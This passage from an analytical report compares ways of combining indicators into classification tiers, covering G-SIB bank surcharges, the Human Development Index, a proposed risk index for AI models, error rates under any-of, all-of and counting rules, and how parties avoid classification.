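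Another possible change would affect only reporting. Banks with more than €200 billion of exposures must publish their indicators, even if they are outside the main sample that the Committee scores. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, finds that a threshold of €350 billion would cut the number of banks reporting from outside the sample by 60%. No bank's score would change, because these banks do not count towards the totals. But outside observers would find it harder to see which banks were approaching the main sample.

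### The November 2026 list

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, publishes the list of G-SIBs each November. The 2026 list, based mainly on data for the end of 2025, has 29 banks, and its membership has not changed since 2023. Gandel (2026) reports that only two banks changed buckets from 2025. BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to 3, and Japan's MUFG moved down from bucket 2 to 1.

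| Bucket | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank, MUFG and State Street |

Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, adds that the FSB attributed the changes in scores largely to the banks' own activity, with complexity having the strongest effect. Relative scoring therefore did not make the 2026 results arbitrary, even though it could in principle change a bank's score when the bank's own activity had not changed. The previous year's changes were also modest, with Bank of America and ICBC moving up and Deutsche Bank moving down (Finadium, *Basel Committee details additional indicators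 in G-SIB assessment*, 2025).

Higher surcharges take effect in January 2028, which gives BNP Paribas more than a year to prepare. Lower surcharges normally apply at once, although a national authority can delay them. Joining the UN's least developed countries category brings benefits, while leaving it takes years, so countries also have time to adjust before their position becomes more demanding.

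A higher bucket does not always raise the capital a bank must hold. BNP Paribas also has a buffer as an important bank within Europe, and Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026) explains that only the higher of the two buffers counts. Both will be 2% in January 2028. The new bucket still raises the bank's required ratio of capital to total exposures from 3.85% to 4.10%, if its other requirements stay the same.

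### Two scores in the United States

American regulators apply a similar "higher of" rule to two composite scores. Under a 2015 rule, the Federal Reserve uses the Basel score to decide whether an American bank is a G-SIB. It then calculates a second score and sets the surcharge by whichever score gives the higher figure. If the first score gives 1.5% and the second gives 3.0%, the surcharge is 3.0%.

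The second score replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, meaning money borrowed for short periods, largely from other financial firms. In a panic, these lenders can quickly stop lending, which forces the bank to sell assets and pushes down prices for everyone else. The Federal Reserve also roughly doubled the scale for the other categories, so the second score tends to produce a higher surcharge.

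Taking the higher of the two results applies an any-of rule to composite scores. A bank faces a surcharge of at least 2% if either score produces one that high. Low values can offset high ones within a score, but not between the two scores.

The second score also doesn't depend on other banks. The Federal Reserve multiplies each bank's amounts by fixed coefficients, based on global totals from 2012 and 2013, instead of dividing them by current totals. A bank can therefore see how its own decisions will affect its score. But inflation and economic growth push scores up. If a bank's exposures had grown at the same rate as the sample's between 2013 and 2024, its Basel score for size would have stayed at, say, 151, but a score with the total fixed at its 2013 level would have risen to 256. The regulator has to revise the coefficients from time to time, or the meaning of the tier will gradually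 change.

*US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported in December that six of the eight American G-SIBs faced higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method, and that reforms at the Federal Reserve could narrow the gap. A 2023 proposal addressed the abrupt boundaries by changing the second surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. Smaller steps reduce the reward for staying just below a boundary, but they give banks more boundaries to watch.

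### Which average to use

The Basel method takes an arithmetic average, so a high score in one category can fully compensate for a low score in another. Some other averages allow less compensation. Suppose one party scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three indicators that run from 0 to 1, and another scores 0.6 on each.

| Way of combining the scores | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.60 |
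| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Quadratic mean | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. The quadratic mean averages their squares and takes the square root. The party with uneven scores ranks lower under the geometric mean and higher under the quadratic mean, while the party with even scores gets the same result under both.

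All five rows belong to one family, the power means:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and p = 2 the quadratic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the highest score as p becomes very large, and the lowest score as p becomes very negative. The any-of rule in earlier sections requires the highest score to reach a cut-off, and the all-of rule requires the lowest score to reach it. The choice of p therefore determines how close a composite comes to either rule.

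The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2008), published by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, illustrates this choice with two countries scored on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If the first country raises one of its scores from 1 to 2, its geometric mean grows by 19%, while a one-point gain raises the second country's by only 4%. A geometric mean thus rewards countries most for improving their weakest scores.

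The weights in an arithmetic average are rates of exchange between indicators, and the handbook also warns against reading them as measures of importance. If one indicator has a weight of 0.4 and another 0.2, a party that loses one point on the first can recover its score by gaining two on the second. Negotiators who say an indicator is "twice as important" may not have meant to accept that trade. The handbook recognises that composites can summarise complicated evidence, but cautions that a badly built one can mislead and that the choice of weights can become a political dispute.

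### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head. Until 2010, the United Nations Development Programme used an arithmetic mean of the three component scores, so high income could fully offset poor health. The *Human Development Report 2010* replaced this with a geometric mean, under which a 1% fall in any one score has the same effect on the index. The change also removed one dispute over scaling, since multiplying every country's score on one component by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

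Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected to the trade-offs that followed from the change. He calculated that one more year of life expectancy would raise a country's index as much as extra income of about $0.51 a head in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 a head in the richest countries.

Zimbabwe's figure comes from how UNDP scaled the components. Life expectancy there was 47 years, which is 27 above UNDP's minimum of 20, so one more year raised that component by 1/27, or 3.7%. Income was $176 a head, barely above the minimum of $163, and UNDP used the logarithm of income. A component so close to zero needs only a tiny gain to rise by 3.7%. The extra income required is approximately

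176 × ln(176 / 163) / 27 ≈ $0.50

UNDP later lowered the bottom of the scale to $100, which by itself would raise the implied value of a year of life sevenfold, to about $3.70.

This does not show that the arithmetic mean was better. Ravallion accepted that components should not be perfect substitutes, but argued that a different formula could have met that requirement with more sensible exchange rates. Treaty drafters should calculate these rates before adopting a score, especially for parties near the bottom of a scale. Under a geometric mean, a zero on any indicator makes the whole score zero.

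### When a high score is bad

The effect of an averaging method depends on whether high scores mean success or danger. The Human Development Index measures success, so its geometric mean prevents high components from hiding a low one. In a measure of danger, a geometric mean would let a low component hide a high one. A quadratic mean, as used in Guillaumont's merged score of poor countries' handicaps, gives high components more weight.

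The UN also uses a quadratic mean in its Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2024. The index covers structural vulnerability to shocks and lack of structural resilience, the underlying capacity to withstand them.

A quadratic mean magnifies errors in the highest scores. For a country that scores 80 on one part of the index and 20 on the other, a small error in the first score changes the result four times as much as an equal error in the second. With an arithmetic mean, both errors would have the same effect. The indicator that dominates the score should therefore be the one that officials measure best, but for small or poor countries it may not be.

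The index also leaves out income, because its designers wanted to identify vulnerable countries that lenders overlook when they judge only by income per head. It treats rich and poor countries with the same structural exposure alike. Supporters regard this as the purpose of the index, but a lender with limited funds may reasonably want to consider ability to pay too. Governments can use a separate income criterion for this, so that wealth doesn't offset vulnerability within the score.

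### A composite risk index for AI models

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, proposed a composite score for AI in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, partly because smaller models were outperforming much larger ones from a few years earlier. She thought compute thresholds as governments had designed them were likely to fail. She recommended combining compute with other measures in a risk index, and replacing fixed thresholds with ones that adjust as models change.

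An index could catch a dangerous model that was trained with little compute, and could give less weight to a large model with narrow abilities. It would also be harder to build than the Basel score. Banks report amounts of money, which regulators can divide by a global total. A model's result on a chemistry test is not a share of anything, so the designers would have to choose a scale for it. They would also have to choose one for compute. On a linear scale, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP scores ten times as high as one trained with 10²⁵. On a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 at 10²¹ FLOP to 1 at 10²⁷, the two score 0.83 and 0.67.

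Compensation, in which low scores offset a high one, is a more serious difficulty. If an index averages the danger from biology, cyberattacks, autonomous action and wide use, a model that scores 0.9 for biology and 0.1 for each of the others gets 0.3, which is lower than a model that scores 0.4 for everything.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Quadratic mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
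| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the second model as the greater risk, although the first could be far more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The first model's inability to carry out cyberattacks does not reduce that danger. A quadratic mean corrects the order here, but using the highest score addresses the concern more directly. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from December 2023, likewise set a model's overall risk level by its highest level in any category.

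Averaging makes more sense when indicators are imperfect measures of the same thing. If five tests all measure skill in biology, averaging them reduces the effect of a faulty test. A sensible design would therefore average the indicators within each kind of danger and apply an any-of rule across the different kinds. The UN instead uses an all-of rule for least developed countries, adding a country to the list only if it meets every criterion. Both designs let one result make up for another only where it can reasonably stand in for it.

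Since 2024, researchers have made more progress on combining measures of capability than on combining measures of risk. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses results from many tests to estimate a single capability score for each model and a difficulty for each test. Its statistical method can compare models even when they were not run on the same tests. It also derives the tests' relative weights from the data, so nobody has to negotiate them. But a general capability score, like an average, can hide an unusual strength in biology, and it contains no information about safeguards or users.

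The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades developers' safety practices in several areas and combines the grades into an overall mark. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade, C+, but only a D for its planning against existential risks. A treaty might want to prevent this kind of compensation, in which better grades in other areas offset a low one. Other organisations publish composite indices that rank countries, rather than models or developers, by AI strength.

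Lawmakers have not followed Hooker's proposal closely. The EU AI Act lists several criteria for designating a model but gives them no weights, and California's SB 53 applies an all-of rule to compute and revenue. An index would give developers more certainty than the EU's list if officials published its formula, but the officials would have to defend every weight.

Her suggestion of adjustable thresholds has some quantitative support. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. For a relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Such a threshold would keep a regulator's workload steady, but it shares a weakness with the Basel score. If every developer used ten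 times as much compute, the threshold would also rise tenfold, so the same models would be covered and a model could escape scrutiny with almost ten times the compute that was once enough for coverage.

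## Missed cases and false alarms under each rule

A rule can misclassify a party by leaving it out of the tier when it belongs there (a miss) or by including it when it does not (a false alarm). A stricter rule usually produces more misses and fewer false alarms. The best rule depends on how much harm each error does and on how the indicators relate to what the tier is meant to capture.

### How indicators relate to the tier

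Several indicators may measure the same trait. Suppose a treaty is meant to cover states with a lot of installed computing power. Customs records, satellite images of data centres and electricity use each give an estimate, and each is sometimes wrong. If two estimates are high and one is low, the low one is probably a mistake. A count or an average works well here because the errors partly cancel. Under an any-of rule the largest overestimate would decide the result, and under an all-of rule the largest underestimate would.

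Indicators may instead measure separate routes to the same harm, such as a warship's heavy guns and large size in the Washington Naval Treaty. An any-of rule suits these indicators. With three routes, a two-of-three rule would miss every party that took only one, even with perfect data.

Finally, the indicators may be ingredients that are harmful only together, such as a battle tank's armour and gun. An all-of rule fits here because a party without all the ingredients does not belong in the tier. In these terms, the debate over the UN's entry rule for least developed countries is partly about whether weak human assets and high vulnerability are ingredients or routes.

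Measurement theorists draw a related distinction. They call an indicator reflective if the trait causes the reading. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* gives the model as

yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the trait, yᵢ is the reading on indicator i, λᵢ is how strongly that reading responds to the trait, and εᵢ is the error. A formative or causal indicator contributes to the trait instead. Reflective indicators tend to rise and fall together, while formative ones need not. It is easy to confuse the two. The researchers behind *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families* concede that their own models treated questionnaire answers as reflective when causal indicators would have been more appropriate.

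The distinction separates repeated measurements from routes and ingredients but groups the latter two together, so it cannot settle the choice between any-of and all-of. The formative model is also controversial. According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors now consider formative measurement irrelevant. The controversy matters less for a treaty than for psychology, because a tier is a legal category that negotiators define, not a trait that exists before anyone measures it.

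### Error rates for three indicators

The error rates are easiest to derive for repeated measurements. Let h be the chance that a state in the tier meets a given threshold, and f the chance that a state outside the tier meets it. Suppose that the errors are independent, so that among states that belong in the tier, meeting one threshold makes meeting another no more likely, and the same is true among states that do not belong. With n indicators, a k-of-n rule then catches this share of the states that belong:

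H = Σ C(n, j) hʲ (1 − h)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j indicators out of n. Replacing h with f gives the share of other states that the rule wrongly includes.

If three indicators each catch 80% of true cases and wrongly flag 10% of other states, a state that belongs in the tier fails all three thresholds with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%, so an any-of rule catches 99.2% of true cases. Such a state meets all three with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, so an all-of rule catches 51.2%. It meets exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so a two-of-three rule catches 38.4% + 51.2% = 89.6%. The table applies these rates to 200 states, of which 10 belong in the tier.

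| Rule | True cases caught | Others wrongly included | Expected misses | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 80% | 10% | 2 | 19 |
| Any-of | 99.2% | 27.1% | 0.08 | 51.5 |
| Two-of-three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 1.04 | 5.3 |
| All-of | 51.2% | 0.1% | 4.88 | 0.2 |

Because so few states belong in the tier, even a modest false-alarm rate means that most of the states placed there don't belong. The any-of rule would include about 61 states, only 10 of them correctly. The two-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single indicator does. The any-of rule misses fewer states than a single indicator but produces more false alarms, and the all-of rule does the reverse.

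Adding indicators sharpens this contrast. With ten indicators of the same quality, any-of wrongly includes 65% of the states outside the tier, and all-of catches only 11% of the states that belong in it. A five-of-ten rule catches 99.4% and wrongly includes 0.2%. As the number of independent indicators grows, the share of thresholds that a state meets approaches 80% for states in the tier and 10% for others, so a rule works well if it requires a share between those two figures. Any-of eventually requires less than 10%, while all-of always requires 100%.

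Noise also affects routes and ingredients. Negotiators cannot simply switch to a count in these cases, but they can measure each route or ingredient with several indicators. Suppose a harm has two routes, with one indicator for each, and a state belongs if it has either. An any-of rule catches 82% of the states with one route and wrongly includes 19% of those with neither. If each route instead has three indicators and counts as present when at least two are positive, the any-of rule catches 90% and wrongly includes 5.5%. Where a harm requires two ingredients, applying the same two-of-three test to each raises the share of true cases that an all-of rule catches from 64% to 80%, and cuts wrongful inclusion of states with only one ingredient from 8% to 2.5%.

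### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

To choose between the rules, negotiators have to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let R be the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. The total cost of a rule, measured in false alarms, is then R times its expected misses plus its expected false alarms. Any-of costs less than two-of-three when

0.08R + 51.49 < 1.04R + 5.32

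which means that R is above 46.17 / 0.96, or about 48. Two-of-three costs less than all-of when

1.04R + 5.32 < 4.88R + 0.19

which means that R is above 5.13 / 3.84, or about 1.3. Two-of-three is therefore the best of the three for any ratio between 1.3 and 48. Negotiators don't need to agree on an exact figure, only on whether missing a state is at least 48 times as bad as wrongly including one, or hardly worse at all.

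These boundaries depend on how many states belong to the tier. If 50 of the 200 states belonged instead of 10, the boundaries would fall to about 7.6 and 0.2. An any-of rule is therefore easier to justify for a broad tier than for one meant for a few states.

Doctors face the same choice when they combine diagnostic tests. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) uses published figures for two blood markers and an ultrasound scan to calculate the accuracy of combined tests for prostate cancer.

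| Rule | Cancers detected | Men without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 99% | 11% |
| Majority | 88% | 55% |
| All-of | 39% | 91% |

The best choice depended on the probability of cancer and the balance between the benefits and harms of treatment. When Böttcher and Felder also accounted for the cost and discomfort of the tests, the majority rule was best for prostate cancer only in a small range of cases where the disease was very likely, and a single blood marker or a pair was often enough. For colorectal cancer, which has more accurate tests, the majority rule was best over a much wider range. It detected 95% of cases and correctly cleared 98% of healthy people.

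The number of measurements needed in the treaty example also differs between rules, because inspectors can stop as soon as the result is certain. Under all-of, they can stop at the first threshold a state fails, and most states fail the first one. Classifying all 200 states would take about 235 measurements on average under all-of, compared with 437 under two-of-three and 527 under any-of. If each measurement is an inspection on foreign soil, needing fewer of them is a good reason to use all-of, though it must be weighed against nearly five expected misses.

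### When indicators share their errors

Independence is a strong assumption. Two estimates of a state's computing power may rely on the same customs data, for instance, and will then be wrong together. Suppose that half the time all three indicators give the same result, as if they were a single indicator, and the other half they are independent. Any-of then catches

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 99.2% = 89.6%

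of true cases. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Rule | Caught: independent | Caught: half shared | Wrongly included: independent | Wrongly included: half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 99.2% | 89.6% | 27.1% | 18.6% |
| Two-of-three | 89.6% | 84.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| All-of | 51.2% | 65.6% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Every difference between the rules halves. The cost ratios of 48 and 1.3 stay the same in this example because the differences in misses and in false alarms shrink by the same proportion. But the choice of rule matters less, and two-of-three loses much of its advantage over a single indicator. If the indicators always agreed, all three rules would catch 80% and wrongly include 10%.

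Clinical data show a similar effect. *The Test Your Memory for Mild Cognitive Impairment (TYM-MCI)* reports results on two memory tests for 58 patients with early Alzheimer's disease or mild impairment and 96 people who had memory complaints but neither condition. An any-of rule flagged 88% of the patients and 15% of the others. By a count from the published table, an all-of rule would have flagged 50% of the patients and 3% of the others. If the tests' errors were independent, their separate results would imply 91% and 17% for any-of and 46% and 1% for all-of. The two rules differed less than independence predicts, though the sample is small and the all-of false-alarm rate is based on only three people.

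The loss can be large when everyone examines the same evidence. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 101 radiologists' separate readings of 182 mammograms. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without it. The researchers then simulated groups that recalled a woman when a set share of members voted to. Depending on the share required, groups of five could recall 86.1% of the women with cancer with about the same rate of false alarms, or reduce false alarms to 22.6% of the women without cancer while detecting about as many cancers.

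Five independent readers with the average rates, deciding by simple majority, would have recalled 90.9% of the women with cancer and only 21.4% of the others. Both figures would have improved at once, by more than the real groups could improve either. Much of the real groups' shortfall probably arises because several readers misread an unclear image in the same way. The benefit of adding readers levelled off at about nine, and the benefit of adding treaty indicators drawn from the same underlying data should level off similarly.

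### The best way to combine yes-or-no results

Counting rules treat all indicators alike, even if some are much more accurate than others. In 1986 Z. Chair and Pramod K. Varshney found the best way to combine independent yes-or-no reports from detectors with known error rates. Their rule weights each report based on how strongly it separates true cases from others.

Suppose indicator i has rates hᵢ and fᵢ. A state that belongs in the tier is hᵢ / fᵢ times as likely to meet the threshold as one that does not. It is (1 − hᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ) times as likely to fail it. If the errors are independent, these ratios can be multiplied across the indicators, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

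L = Σ ln(hᵢ / fᵢ) over thresholds met + Σ ln((1 − hᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)) over thresholds not met

A state should go into the tier when L is at least

ln((states outside × cost of a false alarm) / (states inside × cost of a miss))

Meeting a threshold instead of failing it raises L by

wᵢ = ln(hᵢ(1 − fᵢ) / (fᵢ(1 − hᵢ)))

so the best rule is a weighted count, in which, as *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) puts it, the most reliable reports get the largest weights. These weights measure accuracy. The weights in Alkire and Foster's poverty method, by contrast, can express how much each shortfall matters.

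When all the indicators have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, their weights are equal and the rule becomes a simple count. In the 200-state example, a state that meets one threshold of three has a likelihood ratio of 8 × (2/9)², or 0.395. There are 19 states outside the tier for each one inside, so including this state is worthwhile only if 0.395 is at least 19 / R, which again means R must be at least about 48. For a state that meets two thresholds, the likelihood ratio is 14.2 and the minimum R is again about 1.3. With equal and independent indicators, then, no other way of combining the yes-or-no results can beat the best counting rule, and the cost ratio determines k.

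Counting indicators can work poorly when some are much more accurate than others. Suppose one indicator catches 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of others, while two weak ones each catch 60% and wrongly flag 30%. The strong indicator has a weight of 6.8 and the weak ones 1.25 each, so the two weak ones together cannot outweigh it. If a miss is between about 1.2 and 93 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule ignores the weak indicators. With 10 true cases and 190 others, the strong indicator alone gives 0.5 expected misses and 3.8 expected false alarms, compared with 1.8 and 18.7 under two-of-three.

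*Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) notes that a simple count can be used without knowing how accurate each sensor is. But Abdelkader and colleagues point out that choosing k for a particular false-alarm rate still requires statistical information or test data, and a treaty would have little of either. If an indicator correctly flagged 8 of 10 states known to belong, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, its weight could then be anywhere from about 2 to 6. Equal weights are easier to defend than weights based on so few cases, unless one indicator is clearly much better than the others.

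Correlation between indicators makes the problem harder still. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends the 1986 result to correlated reports, but its rule uses the correlations within every group of two or more indicators. Ten indicators require 1,013 coefficients for states in the tier and another 1,013 for the rest. Correlation also makes the thresholds harder to choose. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reports that the best design for the whole system is generally intractable when sensors' observations are dependent.

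### What a composite gains and loses

A composite score can be more accurate than a count because it uses each reading's distance from the threshold. Suppose readings on each indicator follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for states outside the tier and on 2.12 for states inside it. As in the rates used above, 80% of states inside the tier and 10% of those outside it then exceed a threshold of 1.28. The next table sets the thresholds and the cut-off so that every rule wrongly includes 2.8% of the states outside the tier.

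| Rule | Threshold or cut-off | True cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 2.35 | 80% |
| All-of | 0.51 | 85% |
| Two-of-three | 1.28 | 90% |
| Average of the three readings | 1.10 | 96% |

Averaging the three indicators cuts expected misses from about 1.0 under the two-of-three rule to 0.4, with no extra false alarms. A state with readings of 1.2 on all three indicators shows why. Each reading falls just short of the 1.28 threshold, so all three counting rules with that threshold would leave the state out. But three readings of 1.2 are about 2.4 times as likely from a state in the tier as from one outside it, so they should count toward inclusion, as they do under the average.

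The table also shows that drafters can offset much of a rule's leniency or strictness by adjusting its thresholds. Any-of and all-of differ greatly when they share a threshold of 1.28, but much less when each has a threshold suited to it.

The average loses its advantage when one indicator is badly wrong. *Step 6*, a training guide from the European Commission's research centre (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), describes an arithmetic mean as assuming perfect and constant substitutability, which means that a high reading on one indicator can offset low readings on the others. An error of three points in one of three indicators therefore moves the average by a full point, however implausible the reading. If a fault makes the third indicator read 4 for a state outside the tier, the chance that the average wrongly includes the state rises from 2.8% to 69%. Under two-of-three it rises to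 19%, since at least one of the two sound indicators must also be wrong. If the faulty reading were 10, the average would almost certainly include the state, but the chance under two-of-three would still be 19%.

Two-of-three is less sensitive to one extreme reading because, when the indicators share a scale and a threshold, it gives the same result as comparing the median reading with the threshold. One extreme value cannot move the median beyond the other two readings. Any-of can wrongly include a party because of one reading that is much too high, and all-of can miss a party because of one that is much too low. This holds whether the error is accidental or deliberate. Drafters who want a composite can limit the effect of an extreme reading by capping each indicator, as the Basel Committee does with one of its categories.

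### Evidence from examinations

Examiners use all of these rules. They call an all-of rule conjunctive, an any-of rule disjunctive, and a rule based on the total mark compensatory. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* describes a trial in which 13 trainee surgeons, seven senior and six junior, performed simulated operations at eight stations. Each station had its own pass mark, and so did the total.

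| Rule | Trainees who pass |
|---|---|
| Pass at least one station | 13 |
| Reach the overall mark | 9 |
| Reach the overall mark and pass at least half the stations | 9 |
| Pass every station | 1 |

The study compared the two middle rules, and both passed all seven seniors and two of the six juniors. The first row follows from the results for gallbladder removal, which every trainee passed. If seniority is a rough guide to competence, the any-of rule would have erred by passing all six juniors, and the all-of rule by failing at least six of the seven seniors. Two stations were so hard that only four trainees passed each, which alone would have limited the all-of rule to at most four passes. The trial illustrates the pattern but cannot measure it precisely, because it had only 13 trainees and an imperfect standard of competence.

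A larger study, *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015), examined an all-of rule at Heidelberg University, where 147 medical students had to pass two written papers and a practical test. Each part was fairly reliable (above 0.75, where 1 is perfect), but the overall decisions agreed only moderately with students' estimated true ability. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is complete, was 0.49. One reason was that only seven students missed the mark on any part, so a few errors among them had a large effect.

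An all-of rule can be the right choice even when it is less reliable. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that total marks tend to give more reliable decisions, but that many healthcare educators firmly believe students should pass every part. If safe practice requires both knowledge and practical skill, a high mark on one should not make up for a low mark on the other.

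Heidelberg also let students retake each part twice, which put an any-of rule inside the all-of rule. Möltner and colleagues estimated that only about half of the students who fell short of the minimum requirements would fail overall after retakes, assuming they learned nothing between attempts. A student with a one-in-five chance of passing a test by luck has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

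Regular treaty reviews create the same problem. If a two-of-three rule wrongly includes a state 2.8% of the time, and errors are independent from year to year, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten annual reviews is 25%. Requiring the same result at two successive reviews, as the UN normally does before a country leaves its list of least developed countries, cuts this to under 1%. But it delays the inclusion of states that belong, and it works less well if the same faulty data are used every year.

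## How parties avoid classification under each rule

Error rates for counting rules apply only if parties do not react to the rule. A party that knows the thresholds can change its readings to leave a tier that brings burdens or enter one that brings benefits. The combination rule largely determines how hard this is.

### The cost of escape

Suppose a party exceeds m thresholds under a k-of-n rule and wants to leave the tier. It stays in as long as it meets k thresholds, so it has to get down to k − 1. The number of indicators it must bring below their thresholds is therefore

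m − (k − 1) = m − k + 1

The party will start with the cheapest. If e₁ is the lowest cost of bringing one of its m indicators down, e₂ the next lowest, and so on, the cost of escape is

E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eⱼ, where j = m − k + 1

Suppose a party exceeds the thresholds for all three indicators, and bringing them below their thresholds would cost 2, 5 and 9. To avoid classification, the party must spend at least 2 under an all-of rule, 2 + 5 = 7 under a two-of-three rule, and 2 + 5 + 9 = 16 under an any-of rule.

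| Thresholds the party exceeds | All-of | Two-of-three | Any-of |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| Those that cost 5 and 9 | Already out | 5 | 14 |
| The one that costs 9 | Already out | Already out | 9 |

If membership of the tier costs the party in the first row 10, it will escape under all-of and two-of-three but not under any-of.

Adding an indicator can make a tier easier to leave under an all-of rule but harder to leave under an any-of rule. If the party also exceeds a fourth threshold that costs 1 to get below, its cost of escape falls from 2 to 1 under all-of and rises from 16 to 17 under any-of. One easily altered indicator is therefore enough to make an all-of tier easy to leave.

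The formula assumes that each reduction needs a separate action. A firm that sells a division may lower its turnover and its number of users together, which costs less than making the two reductions separately. Overlapping indicators therefore protect less against avoidance than the same number of independent indicators would, as they do against error.

Under a composite score, a party avoids classification by lowering its total score below the cut-off, and no indicator has its own threshold. The party will cut whichever indicator costs least per point of the total. If lowering indicator i by one point costs pᵢ and the indicator has weight wᵢ, lowering the total by one point through that indicator costs pᵢ / wᵢ.

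| Indicator | Weight | Cost of cutting the indicator by one point | Cost of cutting the composite by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 5.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 | 6.7 |

A party that needs to lower its composite score by six points will reduce B first. If B can fall by only 20 points, this lowers the composite by four points at a cost of 20. The party then reduces A by four points to remove the other two, at a cost of 12, for a total of 32. For a party one point above the cut-off, the cost would be 5. Avoiding classification under a composite rule therefore costs more the further a party is above the cut-off.

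The order of the counting rules reverses when the tier brings benefits, because any-of makes the tier hardest to escape but easiest to enter by manipulation. Under a rule that requires k thresholds, a party that meets m must meet k − m more to enter. If it meets none, and the three thresholds take 2, 5 and 9 units of effort to reach, entry takes 2 units under any-of, 7 under two-of-three and 16 under all-of.

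A party may ask for an override when changing its indicators would do too much harm. Bangladesh passed all three tests for leaving the list of least developed countries, and under the formula it would have had to fail two of them to stop qualifying. That would have meant making its people poorer or less healthy, so Bangladesh asked the UN for more time instead.

### Cosmetic and real changes

Some changes that lower an indicator also reduce what the rule is meant to limit, while cosmetic ones leave the underlying concern as it was. Meta removed business users from Facebook Marketplace, which took the service off the Digital Markets Act's list. This looks like a real change, since a service that few businesses use is hardly an important gateway for them. Regulators should welcome parties leaving a tier in this way, so a rule that is easy to escape is a problem only if the easy changes are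 cosmetic.

The theory of strategic classification deals with cosmetic changes. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books, which raises the pupil's score on the indicator without making the pupil any better prepared.

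The model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule. The Contestant sees it and may then change its own data, but does so only if the change improves its result and costs less than the better result is worth. The Jury wants a rule that still classifies as many cases as possible correctly after the Contestant has responded. The correct classification is the one based on the data before the change.

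For simple costs, the remedy is to move the threshold. Suppose a tier should cover every party with a reading of 100 or more, each point of reduction costs 1, and membership costs a party 15. If the threshold is 100, a party at 114 can get below it by spending just over 14. If the threshold is 85, a party at 100 would have to spend more than 15 to leave, so it stays in. A party at 90, which does not belong in the tier, spends just over 5 to get out. Every party ends up in the right class, but those with readings from 85 to just under 100 have to pay to stay out.

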